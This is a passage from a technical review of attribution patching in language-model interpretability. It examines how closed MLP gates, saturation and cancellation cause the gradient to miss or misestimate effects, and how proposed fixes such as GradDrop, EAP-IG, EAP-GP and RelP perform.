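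Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect of such reversals across a layer. They call the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream the layer's write. Patrawala and colleagues had found in 2025 that the writes of neighbouring layers point partly against each other. The cosine between them averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, where 0 would mean perpendicular and −1 opposite. They suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones.

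To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured damping, which is how much less the next MLP writes along the previous layer's write because that write is in its input. Let v be the previous write, v̂ a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and m(x) the MLP's write for the input x. Then

damping = v̂ · [m(x − v) − m(x)] / ‖v‖

In Llama-3.2-1B, when v is missing from the MLP's input, the MLP adds on average 0.278 of v's length in the direction of v. When v is present, it adds 0.219 of v's length in the opposite direction. The damping is the difference between the two, 0.497.

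Neurons with closed gates produce most of this damping. If v raises a neuron's linear branch u while its gate stays closed, the output, SiLU(g) × u, becomes more negative. When the neuron's output weights point in roughly the same direction as the input weights of its linear branch, the neuron therefore subtracts a little of what it read. In the middle layers that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 53 to 91 per cent of neurons are aligned in this way. Those with closed gates accounted for 71 to 140 per cent of the damping in the ten models. The share can exceed 100 per cent because aligned neurons with open gates amplify the previous write, which offsets part of the damping.

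The researchers then set the output of every closed gate in one MLP to zero and left the MLP's input as it was:

| Model | Damping before | Damping after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.336 | −0.010 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.497 | −0.032 | −0.22 | +0.03 |

Switching off open gates at random instead did not remove the damping, and it made the cosines more negative (−0.27 and −0.33). These cosines exclude each layer's average write and the five dimensions with the largest values.

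A model might make up for the loss of closed-gate outputs if it had time to adapt. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually scaling those outputs to zero. The cosine rose to +0.02, against −0.17 in a control run with normal gates. The model also got worse at predicting text, but that doesn't explain the result, because two controls with limits on their open gates got equally worse and still had cosines of −0.18 and −0.22. The evidence from models trained without closed-gate outputs from the start is weaker, because it covers only one small model size and one training recipe, and a public pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters suggests the opposite.

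Most of the damping is a general property of the MLP and doesn't depend on the particular features the previous layer wrote. In the nine models whose layers opposed each other in this test, the next layer damped what the previous layer wrote only 1.11 to 1.26 times as much as it damped a random vector of the same length.

### Negative values and grammar

Closed gates can also carry specific information. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose pre-activations across many tokens differ most from a normal distribution. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance used to measure the difference. These neurons tend to give very different values for similar inputs.

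One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separated "for" from "the". The researchers listed the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most strongly relative to how similar the tokens were. In eight of those pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero. The two outputs still differ because of GELU's dip below zero, whereas a ReLU would have output zero for both.

To see whether models use these differences, Kong and colleagues took the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer with the most unusual distributions and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to the neurons with the most normal distributions, choosing enough of them to damage the model's general ability to predict text equally. In Llama 3.1 8B this took 40 per cent of all neurons. The next table shows how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability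 than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | 1% most unusual neurons | Control | 1% random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

On eight tests of other abilities, the control raised Llama's error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with 4 for the Wasserstein neurons. The loss of grammar therefore doesn't just reflect a generally weaker model, at least in Llama and Mistral. The effect in Qwen is much smaller.

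Kong and colleagues saw the largest effect when they reversed the sign of the negative outputs, so that −0.28 became +0.28. Doing this to the top 2 per cent of neurons in each layer raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, leaving the model barely able to predict text. They conclude that the sign carries essential information, since flipping it does more harm than removing the output. But flipping changes each output by twice as much as zeroing does, which may explain some of the extra harm.

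These experiments change many neurons in every layer and at every token, so they don't measure the patching effect of any one neuron. But they show that we can't assume the negative range of GELU and SiLU contributes nothing.

### What the gradient registers

The gradient includes the small outputs of closed gates, since its estimate for a change in u is exact while the gate stays fixed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan confirmed that these outputs affect local slopes. They calculated the average damping of a random direction from each neuron's derivatives and compared it with the effect of a small change to the MLP's input. Across 376 layers, the two typically differed by 0.0002. When attribution patching scores an attention head, the backward pass therefore accounts for how later MLPs damp a small change in the head's output.

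The gradient is less reliable when a gate moves within the negative range, as in the Pythia neuron. Suppose g goes from −6 to −1.28 while u stays at 5. The unit's output falls by 1.32, but the slope at −6 predicts a fall of only 0.29. SiLU never goes below −0.28, which limits the error in any one unit, but u can multiply that error.

The gradient misses almost all of the effect when a gate opens. Take 200 copies of the earlier SwiGLU unit, all starting from g = −6 and u = 0.1. If u rises to 2 in every unit while the gates stay at −6, each output falls by 0.028, lowering the metric by 5.6 in total. The gradient predicts this exactly. If one unit opens instead, as in the earlier example, it alone raises the metric by 5.72, and the gradient predicts almost none of that increase.

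## How large is the error in language models, and how much of it comes from MLP gates?

The toy examples show that a closed gate can hide an effect, and trained models have many closed gates. Published comparisons of attribution patching with measured patching effects report errors from 1.4 to 69 per cent. These figures vary so widely partly because the comparisons cover different kinds of nodes and average errors in different ways. None isolates the share that comes from closed MLP gates, but together they narrow its plausible range.

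### Saturated attention in Pythia

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic study of how well attribution patching finds the nodes that matter. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompt pairs, the clean prompt is about which country Barcelona is in, and the source prompt is about which country Beijing is in. They looked for nodes that ranked high by measured effect but low by attribution score.

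They describe the flat-region failure for nonlinear functions in general but demonstrate it only for attention. In Pythia-12B, many of the missed nodes were queries and keys, and patching them often changed an attention weight a lot, as we would expect if the weight was saturated near 0 or 1 on the clean run.

Their repair supports the diagnosis. To score a query, they combine its source value with the clean keys, recompute the softmax, and multiply the change in the attention weights by the slope of the metric with respect to those weights, so the estimate no longer depends on the softmax's slope. In the earlier sigmoid example, where the input moves from −5 to 5, this replaces an estimated change of 0.07 with the true 0.99. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and it accounted for most of the improvement among the attention nodes on the Barcelona prompt.

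Kramár and colleagues used each neuron's post-activation as the node from the start, so the gradient doesn't pass through the neuron's own GELU. Their neuron experiments therefore can't show how often that GELU hides the neuron's effect. The experiments could still have revealed neurons whose effects were hidden by GELUs in later layers, but Kramár and colleagues trace the worst misses to another cause.

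### Cancellation and GradDrop

That other cause is cancellation, here between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream while all later layers keep their clean values, and the indirect effect passes through those layers.

As evidence, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three most serious neuron false negatives that their remedy corrected. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

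A ratio of 5.35 means that later layers cancel most of the neuron's direct effect. If the total effect is 1 and the direct effect is 5.35, the indirect effect is −4.35. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the size of the indirect effect by 23 per cent gives a total effect of 5.35 − 5.35 = 0. At a ratio of 12.2, overstating the indirect effect by 9 per cent is enough to bring the estimated total to zero.

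Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a similar result for parts of a vector. To first order, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found a single direction in the final state that moved the model's answer three times as far as the whole state did.

The remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. It computes the score once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and combines the results:

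GradDrop = (|AtP₁| + |AtP₂| + … + |AtP_L|) / (L − 1)

Here AtP₁ is the score without any path through layer 1, and so on. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

The next table shows the results of GradDrop on three toy neurons in a 24-layer model. Each indirect effect runs through a single later layer. The last two rows are the GELU examples from earlier, in which patching a neuron moves a later unit's input to 2.

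| Neuron | True effect | AtP score | GradDrop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect 5.35, indirect effect −4.35 estimated as −5.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Later GELU goes from −3 to 2, no direct effect | 1.96 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Later GELU goes from −1.4 to 2, direct effect 0.44 | 2.51 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

GradDrop gives the first neuron a usable score because dropping the indirect path leaves the large direct one. It does nothing for the second neuron, whose only path runs through the saturated unit and already has a gradient near zero. In the third case the score rises about sixfold but is still below 1 per cent of the effect. GradDrop only removes paths from the sum, so it can't recover the 2.07 that the gradient misses when the GELU opens.

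A large improvement under GradDrop is therefore good evidence that the gradient contained opposing terms, since saturation alone would not have produced it. The ratio of 0 needs a further explanation, because a neuron with no direct effect has nothing direct to cancel its indirect effects. Its opposing terms may have come from different indirect paths.

MLP gates could still have contributed to all three cases. Cancellation makes a score collapse only if the estimate of one path is wrong, and Kramár and colleagues name GELU and softmax as sources of that error. They didn't test which of the two was responsible.

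They also found that GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the pair. Saturation may depend on it less. In one of their tests, every clean prompt contained a noun that takes "a", such as "boat", and every source prompt contained a noun that takes "an", such as "apple". A unit that responds only to "an" nouns would be off in all the clean runs, so averaging wouldn't reveal it.

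The study measured how well the scores rank nodes but didn't report how close the scores came to the measured effects. Attribution patching ranked the nodes well. The corrected version missed a small minority of them, and performance was only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages.

### Errors in a model without MLPs

Attribution patching can be inaccurate even in a model without MLP gates. An earlier paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compares estimated and measured effects for connections between components in a four-layer, attention-only transformer completing argument names in Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The error must therefore have come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention or the normalisation of the residual stream.

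The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, but the correlation is too weak to support the paper's inference that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. In ordinary least-squares regression, the slope for predicting A from B multiplied by the slope for predicting B from A equals R², which is 0.27 here. Swapping the axes would therefore give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching halves the effects. The two slopes are nearly equal because the estimates and the measured effects have nearly the same spread.

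Individual connections give better evidence of overestimation. The effect of the one described earlier levelled off, and two other outliers behaved the same way. Those two started at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the paper suggests that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. But all three were outliers with high scores, so inspecting them was likely to reveal overestimates and could not have revealed false negatives.

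Although individual scores can be far off, their ranking still recovered known circuits better overall than a method that patches connections one by one.

### Neurons before and after the activation function

Zhang and Wang measured error sizes more widely. In their main comparison, the second prompt is a copy of a factual prompt with a random token in the third position, and the metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. They sampled 256 neurons per layer and also tested attention heads and whole residual-stream vectors. The table shows the median error as a share of the measured effect.

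| Model | Neuron, pre-activation | Neuron, post-activation | Attention head | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32.8% | not reported | 5.1% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 45.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% | not reported | not reported |

The gap between the two neuron columns is the most direct evidence about activation functions. As in the worked GELU example, the two patches have the same effect and only the pre-activation score depends on the neuron's own slope, so the extra error must come from the GELU. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error is 6.2 per cent from the later layers alone and 35.4 per cent with the neuron's own GELU included. Both figures cover 27,393 combinations of neuron and prompt. The Pythia-410M samples are smaller and differ in size (5,871 and 2,943), so their errors are harder to compare.

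The corrected method from Kramár and colleagues lowered the pre-activation error in Pythia-410M only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent. A small reduction is expected, because neither of the method's two changes affects a neuron's own GELU. The result also isn't a clean test of GradDrop, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version. They describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original drops whole layers.

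### Does the error come from later layers?

Zhang and Wang nevertheless conclude that the later network's response is the main source of error and that the nonlinear function at the node matters less. This is plausible for attention heads and residual-stream vectors, which have no activation function of their own. For pre-activations, it conflicts with the gap in the table.

They tested the idea by trying to predict the error from the GELU's curvature at the clean value, GELU″(z). It had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the metric. When they used

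½ × GELU″(z) × (Δz)²

to correct the scores, the error rose above 750 per cent, far worse than with no correction.

One problem is that this formula predicts the error in h, not in the metric. Converting one to the other requires multiplying by k, the slope of the metric with respect to h, which differs from neuron to neuron. For example, when z goes from −1 to 1, the GELU's output rises by exactly 1. If k is 0.05 and everything after the unit is linear, the metric rises by 0.05.

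| Estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score | −0.008 | 117% |
| Score plus ½ × GELU″(z) × (Δz)² | 0.476 | 851% |
| Score plus ½ × k × GELU″(z) × (Δz)² | 0.016 | 68% |

All of the error in this example comes from the unit's own function, but the correction without k still makes the error much worse. A variable k would also weaken the correlation between the two curvatures, even if the later layers were linear.

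Another of their experiments comes close to testing the correction with k included. They measured 128 pre-activation neurons in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the model's last layer, so only the final normalisation and a linear step separate these neurons from the logits. With the raw logit as the metric, the median error was still 33.3 per cent, about the same as across all layers. Later attention heads and MLPs can't have caused this error, because none follow layer 23.

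Zhang and Wang's own correction, which uses the curvature of the metric, cut this error to 9.4 per cent. They treat normalisation as nearly linear under ordinary conditions. If it is, the curvature of the metric in the last layer is close to k × GELU″(z), and their correction nearly matches the last row of the table. Local curvature therefore seems to work for typical neurons when scaled correctly.

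The second-order correction doesn't work for a unit deep in a flat region. In the GELU example that goes from −3 to 2, the curvature at −3 is −0.031, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.031) × 25 = −0.39. Adding it changes the estimate from −0.06 to −0.45, although the true change is +1.96. For a ReLU, the curvature at −3 is exactly zero, so the correction does nothing. Curvature at a flat point can't predict a jump that begins far from that point, even if the unit's own function causes the whole error. A low correlation between the error and curvature at the clean value is therefore not evidence that the error arises in later layers.

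Zhang and Wang's bound on the remaining error is valid but too loose to help here either. For a smooth metric, the remainder after the second-order term is at most L₃ × |Δz|³ / 6, where L₃ limits how fast the curvature can change. For a GELU followed by a linear step with k = 1, they give L₃ as about 0.78. When z moves by 5, this allows an error of up to 16, which is eight times the effect itself.

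### Why the median doesn't count closed gates

The second-order correction lowered the median error across all layers of Pythia-410M from 35.2 to 11.7 per cent, which also suggests that most of the pre-activation error in this sample isn't the kind that makes an important unit look irrelevant. The correction could not have helped this much if the typical neuron had moved out of a deep flat region. It works when a gate is only just closed. For example, if z goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the first-order estimate is 0.13, the second-order estimate is 0.44, and the true change is 0.50.

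The median also mixes errors in both directions. These are the errors for the four GELU cases worked through earlier, as a share of the true change:

| Case | Clean z | Source z | Relative error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off to on | −3 | 2 | 103% | missed |
| On to off | 2 | −3 | 177% | overestimated |
| Off to off | −3 | −1 | 85% | underestimated |
| On to on | 2 | 3 | 4% | slightly overestimated |

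A score of zero has a relative error of 100 per cent, but the relative error of an overestimate has no upper limit. A high average error could therefore come mainly from overestimates, which verification can catch.

A unit can also have a large relative error when its output barely changes. If z moves from −1 to −1.5, the gate stays closed and the output changes by only 0.06, but the score is wrong by 29 per cent. Since most units are off at most tokens, and a random token in the third position may change many of them only a little, small changes like this could account for much of the 35 per cent. Zhang and Wang don't break the errors down by direction or by whether the unit switched on.

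A median is also a poor guide to the error for the nodes with the largest effects, which researchers care about most. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five heads with the largest effects and divided it by the range of measured effects. The result varied from 7 to 69 per cent across fourteen combinations of model and task.

One of these heads, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, detects repeated tokens, which helps the model work out who receives the drink in "John gave a drink to". Its score of 0.174 underestimated its measured effect of 0.765, so it fell from 7th place to 27th among 144 heads. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang attribute the error to a nonlinear interaction between the head's function and the swapped names. They didn't determine whether attention or MLP units in later layers produced it.

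### Models with gated units

The neuron comparison covers only models with GELU units. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses SwiGLU, Zhang and Wang patched the output vectors of whole MLP blocks and found a median error of 45.6 per cent. A block produces this vector after multiplying its two branches, so its own gates can't contribute to the error, but gates in later blocks can, as can attention and normalisation. Errors are similar for residual-stream vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia, which suggests that the effect of patching a large vector is difficult to approximate whatever activation function the model uses.

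Zhang and colleagues patched individual neurons in gated models. In three layers of Gemma-2-9B, which uses GeGLU, they measured all 14,336 neurons per layer and divided the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects. For plain attribution patching, this ratio was 1.4 to 1.8 per cent, depending on the task. We would expect errors this small if the node is the unit's output h, after the gate.

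Attribution patching could still completely miss two neurons with 100 times the average effect and stay within the reported error, because each accounts for only 0.7 per cent of the summed effects. But large false negatives seem rare among neurons in these layers, since measuring a few hundred of the highest-scoring neurons was almost always enough to identify the ten with the largest effects. This evidence covers only three tasks: tracking names, recalling facts and matching verbs to subjects.

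In roughly half of the prompt-layer combinations in Gemma, at least three quarters of the neurons had errors with the same sign. A common cause later in the network would explain this more easily than thousands of separate gates, because the gates feed output weights that point in many directions.

### An experiment that would isolate gate saturation

Measuring the effect of gate saturation would require separate tests for a unit's own gate and for gates in later layers. A SwiGLU model such as Llama 3.1 8B would suit both.

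For a unit's own gate, the test could go as follows:

1. Run a set of prompt pairs and store the gate branch g and the linear branch u of every unit in both runs.
2. Group the units by whether the gate is open on the clean run and on the source run. Sample equally from each group, since a random sample would contain few gates that open.
3. Patch g alone, u alone and h in each sampled unit. Leave out very small effects, and divide each remaining score by its measured effect, keeping the sign.
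4. Swap the two prompts and repeat.

If saturation matters, the ratio for g should be near zero when the gate starts in a flat region and opens, and well above 1 when it closes. Swapping the prompts should swap the two results. The linear branch serves as a control because, with the gate fixed, h is exactly proportional to u, so any error in the score for u must come from later layers.

For gates in later layers, researchers would first patch every neuron and head in one early layer, whatever its score, and select those with a large effect and a score near zero. They would then repeat these patches while holding at their clean values any later gates that were closed and nearly flat on the clean run. In the earlier SwiGLU example, this lowers the upstream neuron's effect from 5.72 to −0.03, close to its score of −0.04. If a missed node's effect in a real model also falls to about its score,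 the closed gates explain the false negative.

Holding the same number of randomly chosen gates fixed would show whether any large restriction has this result. Holding the attention weights fixed would measure how much saturated attention contributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz already do this by freezing all later attention patterns and recording how much of an effect disappears. The shares for gates and attention need not add up to 100 per cent, because a gate may open only after an attention head has changed the gate's input.

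## Which replacements for the local gradient recover the missed effect?

Most repairs of attribution patching still multiply the node's difference between runs by a slope, and change only how they obtain the slope. In a simple test, patching the GELU unit from −3 to 2 raises the metric by 1.96, so the right slope is 1.96 / 5 = 0.39, whereas the gradient at −3 is −0.012. One rule in the table, from *RelP* by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), treats the gate Φ(z) as a constant.

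| Slope used | Value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at −3 (attribution patching) | −0.012 | −0.06 |
| Secant slope between −3 and 2 | 0.392 | 1.96 |
| Average of five gradients between −3 and 2 | 0.392 | 1.96 |
| Φ(−3), the RelP rule | 0.001 | 0.007 |

A method that passes this test can still fail in a model, where each unit has many inputs. RelP fails the test but has some of the best published agreement with activation patching.

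### Using the unit's values from both runs

As with the post-activation node, subtracting GELU(−3) from GELU(2) gives the unit's true change without another pass. Multiplying DeepLIFT's secant slope by the change in input gives the same result.

A SwiGLU unit needs one more step, because its output is the product of S = SiLU(g) and u. Multiplying each branch's change by the average of the other branch's two values accounts for the whole difference. For the patch from (−6, 0.1) to (3, 2), this gives

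2.873 × 1.05 + 1.421 × 1.9 = 3.02 + 2.70 = 5.72

The interaction term, which was 95 per cent of the change, is now split equally between the branches.

An upstream neuron is harder. Its score has to pass back through the unit, and the unit's secant slope reflects everything that changed between the runs, not only this neuron. Suppose again that a neuron a feeds a GELU unit with a clean pre-activation of −3:

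| Change in z from a | Change in z from other neurons | Effect of patching a | AtP score | Score with secant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 1.96 |
| +1 | +4 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| +5 | −4 | 1.96 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

In the second row, the secant slope assigns *a* one fifth of an effect that requires all the neurons together. In the last row, the unit is off in both runs and the secant slope between them is −0.04, so *a* remains a false negative.

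Recomputing the nonlinear function separately for each neuron would give the right answer in all three rows. We would add to the clean value of z only the change that a causes, apply the GELU, and multiply the resulting change in the GELU's output by the slope of the metric with respect to that output. The query-key fix by Kramár and colleagues does this kind of recomputation for attention, where it is practical because a query or key enters only its own head's softmax.

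An MLP neuron feeds many nonlinear functions in later layers. In Pythia-410M, recomputing each later unit once for every earlier neuron takes about 4.6 billion recomputations per token position, or roughly 15 for every weight in the model's layers. This is still much less work than running a forward pass for each of the 98,304 neurons, but it covers only direct connections. If the neuron acts on a unit through a layer in between, that layer has to be recomputed too, and following every such route amounts to running the patched model.

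### Averaging the gradient along a path

The five gradients in the first table come from the midpoints of five equal steps between −3 and 2:

| z | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.038 | −0.127 | 0.133 | 0.867 | 1.127 |

Their average is 0.392. With so few samples, the estimate depends on where they are placed. Five equally spaced points that include −3 but not 2 give 1.40, and five that include 2 but not −3 give 2.50. For the SwiGLU unit, five midpoints on the straight line between the runs give 5.67, close to the true 5.72.

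Giving each node its own path would take longer than patching it, so path averaging saves time only if many nodes share a path.

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG in 2024. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), the version of attribution patching that scores connections. As Arora and colleagues describe it, EAP-IG moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all activations change together. It averages the gradient at each node over the steps and multiplies the average by the total difference in the node's activation between the two prompts.

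They point out that EAP-IG is almost the same as conductance, but with a mistake in the path integral. Unlike conductance, EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, which is correct only if the node moves at a steady rate. Suppose neuron a stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 5, taking the GELU unit from −3 to 2. The slope is −0.012 in the first half and averages 0.39 in the second, so EAP-IG's score is about 0.95. Conductance gives the true effect, 1.96, which is about twice as large.

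Even with correct weights, a shared path has the same limits as a shared secant slope. If all of the unit's inputs move at a steady rate, the average gradient equals the secant slope, and the scores match the last column of the three-case table. The unit that is off in both runs stays off along the entire path, so EAP-IG misses the neuron that could turn it on by itself.

The published circuit results don't show a consistent benefit. Arora and colleagues report scores for Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The benchmark averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better.

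| Method | Naming the recipient | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
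| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On average, the plain gradient did as well as RelP and slightly better than path averaging. The comparison slightly favors RelP, because its row shows the best of several variants.

### Steering the path away from flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, blame EAP-IG's errors on saturation along its integration path. For one connection in GPT-2 Small, they found that the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that sampling gradients in such stretches makes the score less responsive to changes in the activation, and they propose a path that avoids these stretches.

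Flat stretches do not cause errors by themselves, however. In the GELU example, the two samples at −2.5 and −1.5 add almost nothing to the total, but they belong in the average because they cover two fifths of the path. Without them, the average slope rises to 0.71 and the estimate to 3.55, nearly twice the true change. Leaving out the flat part did help in Miglani and colleagues' image model, but the gradients in that part were large.

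At each step of its path, EAP-GP computes which direction from the current activation would most quickly bring the model's output closer to the output for the replacement activation, then moves a fixed distance in that direction. It then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the original difference between the runs.

This procedure moves z in the wrong direction in the GELU example. The target output is higher than the current one, but the slope at −3 is negative, so lowering z is the fastest way to raise the output locally. A step of length 1 takes z to −4, and four more take it to −8. The resulting score is −0.0005, closer to zero than the AtP score. With a ReLU, the gradient is exactly zero and gives no direction. In a real model, the path changes whole activation vectors, and gradients through open units can move it out of the flat region. But if the output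 can change only through a closed gate, the gradient can't guide the path to that change.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested EAP-GP on six datasets, using three sizes of GPT-2. Its circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size from earlier gradient methods, by as much as 17.7 per cent on one dataset. They also matched circuits that researchers had worked out by hand about as well as the earlier methods' circuits did, or better. The gain in faithfulness doesn't establish whether saturated units had hidden the new connections.

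### Paths that are flat from end to end

Pramanik and colleagues make a stronger claim in support of HETA, their token attribution method. They argue that integrated gradients can fail in flat regions just as the ordinary gradient does. Their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The ReLU's pre-activation rises from −4 to −2, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and both inputs get an attribution of zero. Yet moving on to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1, which they take as evidence that the inputs matter.

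But the output is 0 at both ends of their path. By completeness, the attributions must add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which is zero, so the method misses nothing. To explain the output at (2.1, 0), we have to put that point at one end of the path. On the path from (0, 0) to (2.1, 0), the ReLU is on for the last 4.8 per cent, and the integral gives x₁ an attribution of 2.1 × 0.048 = 0.1, the entire change in output.

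The same reasoning applies to their argument about smooth functions. If a GELU's pre-activation stays far below zero along the path, its output hardly changes, so small attributions are correct.

There are two related difficulties. The first is numerical. Ten midpoint samples between (0, 0) and (2.1, 0) all fall where the ReLU is inactive, so the estimate is zero, while twenty samples give 0.105. The second is the mixture of runs, as in the min(i₁, i₂) example. Completeness doesn't help there because it concerns the joint replacement.

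HETA adds two signals to a measure of how strongly attention links each token to the output. One is the curvature of the output, which, like the gradient, is exactly zero when a ReLU is off. The other is the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked. Masking actually changes the input, so it can reveal an effect that the gradient misses, but it takes a forward pass for each token.

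Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA located the relevant sentences far better than integrated gradients, scoring 4.80 against −0.34 in GPT-J. As they define the measure, though, non-negative attributions like HETA's can't score above 1, so these scores are hard to interpret.

### RelP and the closed gate

RelP takes its slopes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of methods that passes the output score back through a network and divides it among each layer's inputs. In practice, this means holding parts of the nonlinear steps constant during the backward pass:

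- **GELU and SiLU:** the gate is constant, so the slope of z × Φ(z) is Φ(z).
- **Normalisation:** the number that divides the residual stream is constant.
- **Linear steps:** the slope is the ordinary gradient.
- **Products of two branches:** the gradient is halved.

An optional rule also holds attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

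For GELU, RelP uses the ratio GELU(z) / z = Φ(z), which is the secant slope between 0 and z because GELU(0) = 0. RelP therefore compares the clean value with zero, whereas a patch compares it with the source value. If the clean value is −3, both it and zero lie on the closed side of the gate, so the comparison contains no information about what happens at a source value of 2.

With a source value of 2, the scores for different clean values are:

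| Clean z | AtP score | RelP score | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.00005 | 0.000002 | 1.95 |
| −3 | −0.06 | 0.007 | 1.96 |
| −1.4 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 2.07 |
| −0.75 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 2.11 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

RelP helps when the gate is only slightly closed. Φ(z) is always positive, so the scores have the right sign and no longer vanish at the bottom of the GELU's dip. This also prevents the earlier false cancellation between a direct route and a GELU at −1.4. RelP gives that neuron a score of 0.72, compared with 0.004 for attribution patching and a true effect of 2.51. For a ReLU, the gate is exactly 0 or 1, so RelP gives the ordinary gradient.

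### How 0.007 and 0.956 can both be right

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the recipient of an object. The second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. These are the correlations with the measured effects for a selection of their models:

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
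|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The nodes in the first two columns are the output vectors of whole MLP blocks, so only closed gates in later blocks could hide their effects. Patching one of these vectors also changes the residual stream a lot, which disturbs the normalisation and attention patterns after it.

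In the plots for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, much of the improvement is at the first MLP block. Nanda had already found that linear estimates are unreliable there, because this block works as an extension of the token embeddings. For the residual stream, Nanda blamed the size of the vectors and the normalisation step, which RelP treats as linear. These explanations don't involve closed gates. But the experiment applied all the rules together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

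A correlation also depends mostly on the nodes with the largest effects. Take ten nodes with patching effects of 10, 5, 1.96, 1, 0.5 and five zeros:

| Node with the wrong score | True effect | Score | Correlation over all ten nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Third largest | 1.96 | 0.007 | 0.98 |

In each row, the other nine scores are exact. Missing the largest node ruins the correlation, but missing the third largest hardly affects it. So a method that fixes the score of one dominant MLP block can greatly raise the correlation and still miss other nodes completely. A correlation of 0.006 also doesn't mean all of attribution patching's scores were useless.

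RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small its correlation for them was slightly lower than the plain gradient's (0.962 against 0.979). Its weakest results were for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which has gated units. No correlation for that model exceeded 0.63.

### The half rule in gated units

LRP needs the rule for products to conserve the total score. If we hold the sigmoid in a SwiGLU unit constant, the output becomes a constant times g × u. Multiplying each input by its gradient then counts the output twice, once for each branch. Arora and colleagues prove that halving the gradient makes the attributions sum to the output.

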